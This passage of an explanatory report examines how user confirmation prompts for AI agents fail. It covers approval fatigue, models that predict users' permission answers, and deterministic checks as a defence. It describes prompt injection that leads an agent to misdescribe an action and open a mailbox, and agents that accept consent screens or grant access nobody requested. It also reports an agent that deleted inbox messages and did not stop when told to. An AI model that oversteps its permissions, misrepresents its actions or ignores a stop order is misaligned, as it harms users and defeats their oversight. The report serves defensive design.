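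The simulation had no attacker and no real consequences, so it cannot predict how people would respond to an injected purchase. It lasted about 11 minutes, too short to measure fatigue over weeks of use. It does show that people approve actions they didn't ask for, even when the approval requests are few and clearly worded.

Evidence on longer use comes mostly from programmers. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% came to approve more. Their comments suggested that this came more from habit than from earned trust, though the agents may have improved. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. The researchers propose keeping the button but limiting each grant to a specific boundary,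 so that a careless click permits less. Some users turn prompts off altogether, as they had in 80 of the 290 file incidents.

### Predicting the user's answer

If people answer badly when software asks too often, a model could learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this idea in a study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who tested con artists' methods on agents.)

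In one study, 205 people in the United States imagined training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. They could answer "always," "yes, but ask next time," "no, but ask next time," or "never." Five questions included data that the task did not need, and every question included a warning that this could happen.

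Participants' answers varied greatly by subject. They chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment data and 22.2% of financial data. Their answers also varied with the sensitivity of the data, the tool that asked for it, and their age, familiarity with AI and concern for privacy. Within one subject, most people answered fairly consistently, and many answered much as others did, which makes it possible to predict their answers.

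Almost all participants (97%) also agreed at least once to share unnecessary data. They shared such data 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. A request that makes clear whether the data is needed could therefore change many answers, but so could an attacker's false explanation.

The prediction model combined a language model, which received a person's earlier answers, with a method that shopping sites use to recommend products based on what similar customers chose. It matched people's answers 85.1% of the time. A program that always shared would have scored 69.3%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were "always". The model scored 66.9% without a person's earlier answers and 77.7% with answers to one to four earlier queries.

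The model was more accurate when it could decline to answer. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered only about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user. It was least accurate on payment details (59.1%), where errors do the most harm. Wu and colleagues also tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out the two options to be asked next time, which on average made up more than half of the answers, so they measured accuracy on the cases that people found easiest to settle.

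Accuracy here means agreement with the user, even when the user chose badly. Someone who shares unnecessary data will train an assistant to do the same. The record also doesn't show whether an approval reflects a preference or a tired user just wanted to close a window. If a user always approves messages to her contacts, a model that learned from this might have approved the phishing messages that Zenity's attack sent through WhatsApp. Answers about imagined situations are also a problem because, as *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) points out, people's stated security preferences often differ from what they do.

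A model can still help choose which questions to ask. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model compared each action with the user's task and either allowed it or referred it to the participant. It allowed eight of the 11 actions that the task required and referred all seven that the task did not require, which cut the number of requests from 18 to 10. The participants then approved 46.1% of those seven unwanted actions. The model was tested on only one scripted day with no hostile text, but the results suggest that automating harmless approvals is safer than automating risky ones. Yan proposes that software could also turn repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it.

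### When the user never sees the real request

A confirmation request protects the user only if it accurately describes what the agent will do. If the model writes the request, an attacker who controls the model also influences the description. For example, a malicious comment on a web page could lead the agent to ask whether it may "load the rest of the article" and then open the mailbox, which the user never knowingly approved.

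Sites design their confirmation screens for a person to read and click, but an agent in the user's session can click them for her. Hossen's agents did this when they approved access that nobody had requested. Cookie banners are a milder and much more common case. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026), a test of browsing agents on mock websites, describes how an agent can answer a banner without the user knowing there was a choice. The site then records consent she never gave. A site's screen is a check on the agent only if the harness hands it to the user, as Google intends for terms of service and Anthropic for authorisations.

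During a long task, the user may be asleep or at work when the agent needs an answer. OpenAI's cloud browser pauses when it needs confirmation. Pausing is safe, but the user may return to a question about a page she has never seen and approve the action without studying the page, just so the task can finish. The alternative is to continue without her answer, which ChatGPT Agent could do in some cases, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index. That is reasonable for the layout of a slide, but an agent should not make a payment or grant access unless the user has approved it.

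### Requests written by ordinary code

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was text in a prompt, and no code enforced it.

Ordinary code, rather than the model, can trigger the request for confirmation. Before Chrome's agent opens a banking or medical site, the browser checks the address against a list of sensitive sites and prompts the user if it finds a match, according to 9to5Google. The check is deterministic, so a planted comment cannot make the browser skip it, and the code can take the address from the browser's own record rather than the model's description. Notebookcheck reported in August that users of OpenAI's cloud browser can inspect the address and a preview of the form before signing in to a site, and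 that a separate model checks for phishing.

Code can also ask less often. If it asked about only one step in 20 in the earlier example, and the harmful step was one of those, the user would answer about one request a day and spend less than seven minutes reading them over eight weeks. Reversible actions may need no question. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards.

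Asking the user works best for steps that code can detect, such as opening a listed site, filling in a saved password or moving text between origins. Purchases and messages are harder to detect from a click. For these, Chrome's agent only "will try to pause", which relies on a model to detect that the step is risky. An attacker who disguises the step can prevent the agent from asking.

Users can answer a request wrongly even when it is clearly worded and written by a trustworthy author. The requests in Yan's experiment were fixed, plain-language descriptions that gave the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who decided on every action still approved two in five of the unrequested ones. The descriptions did not point out that the user had never asked for the step. Where software can establish that a user did not ask for a step, as Hossen's check at the service does for access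 grants, it can refuse the step without asking her.
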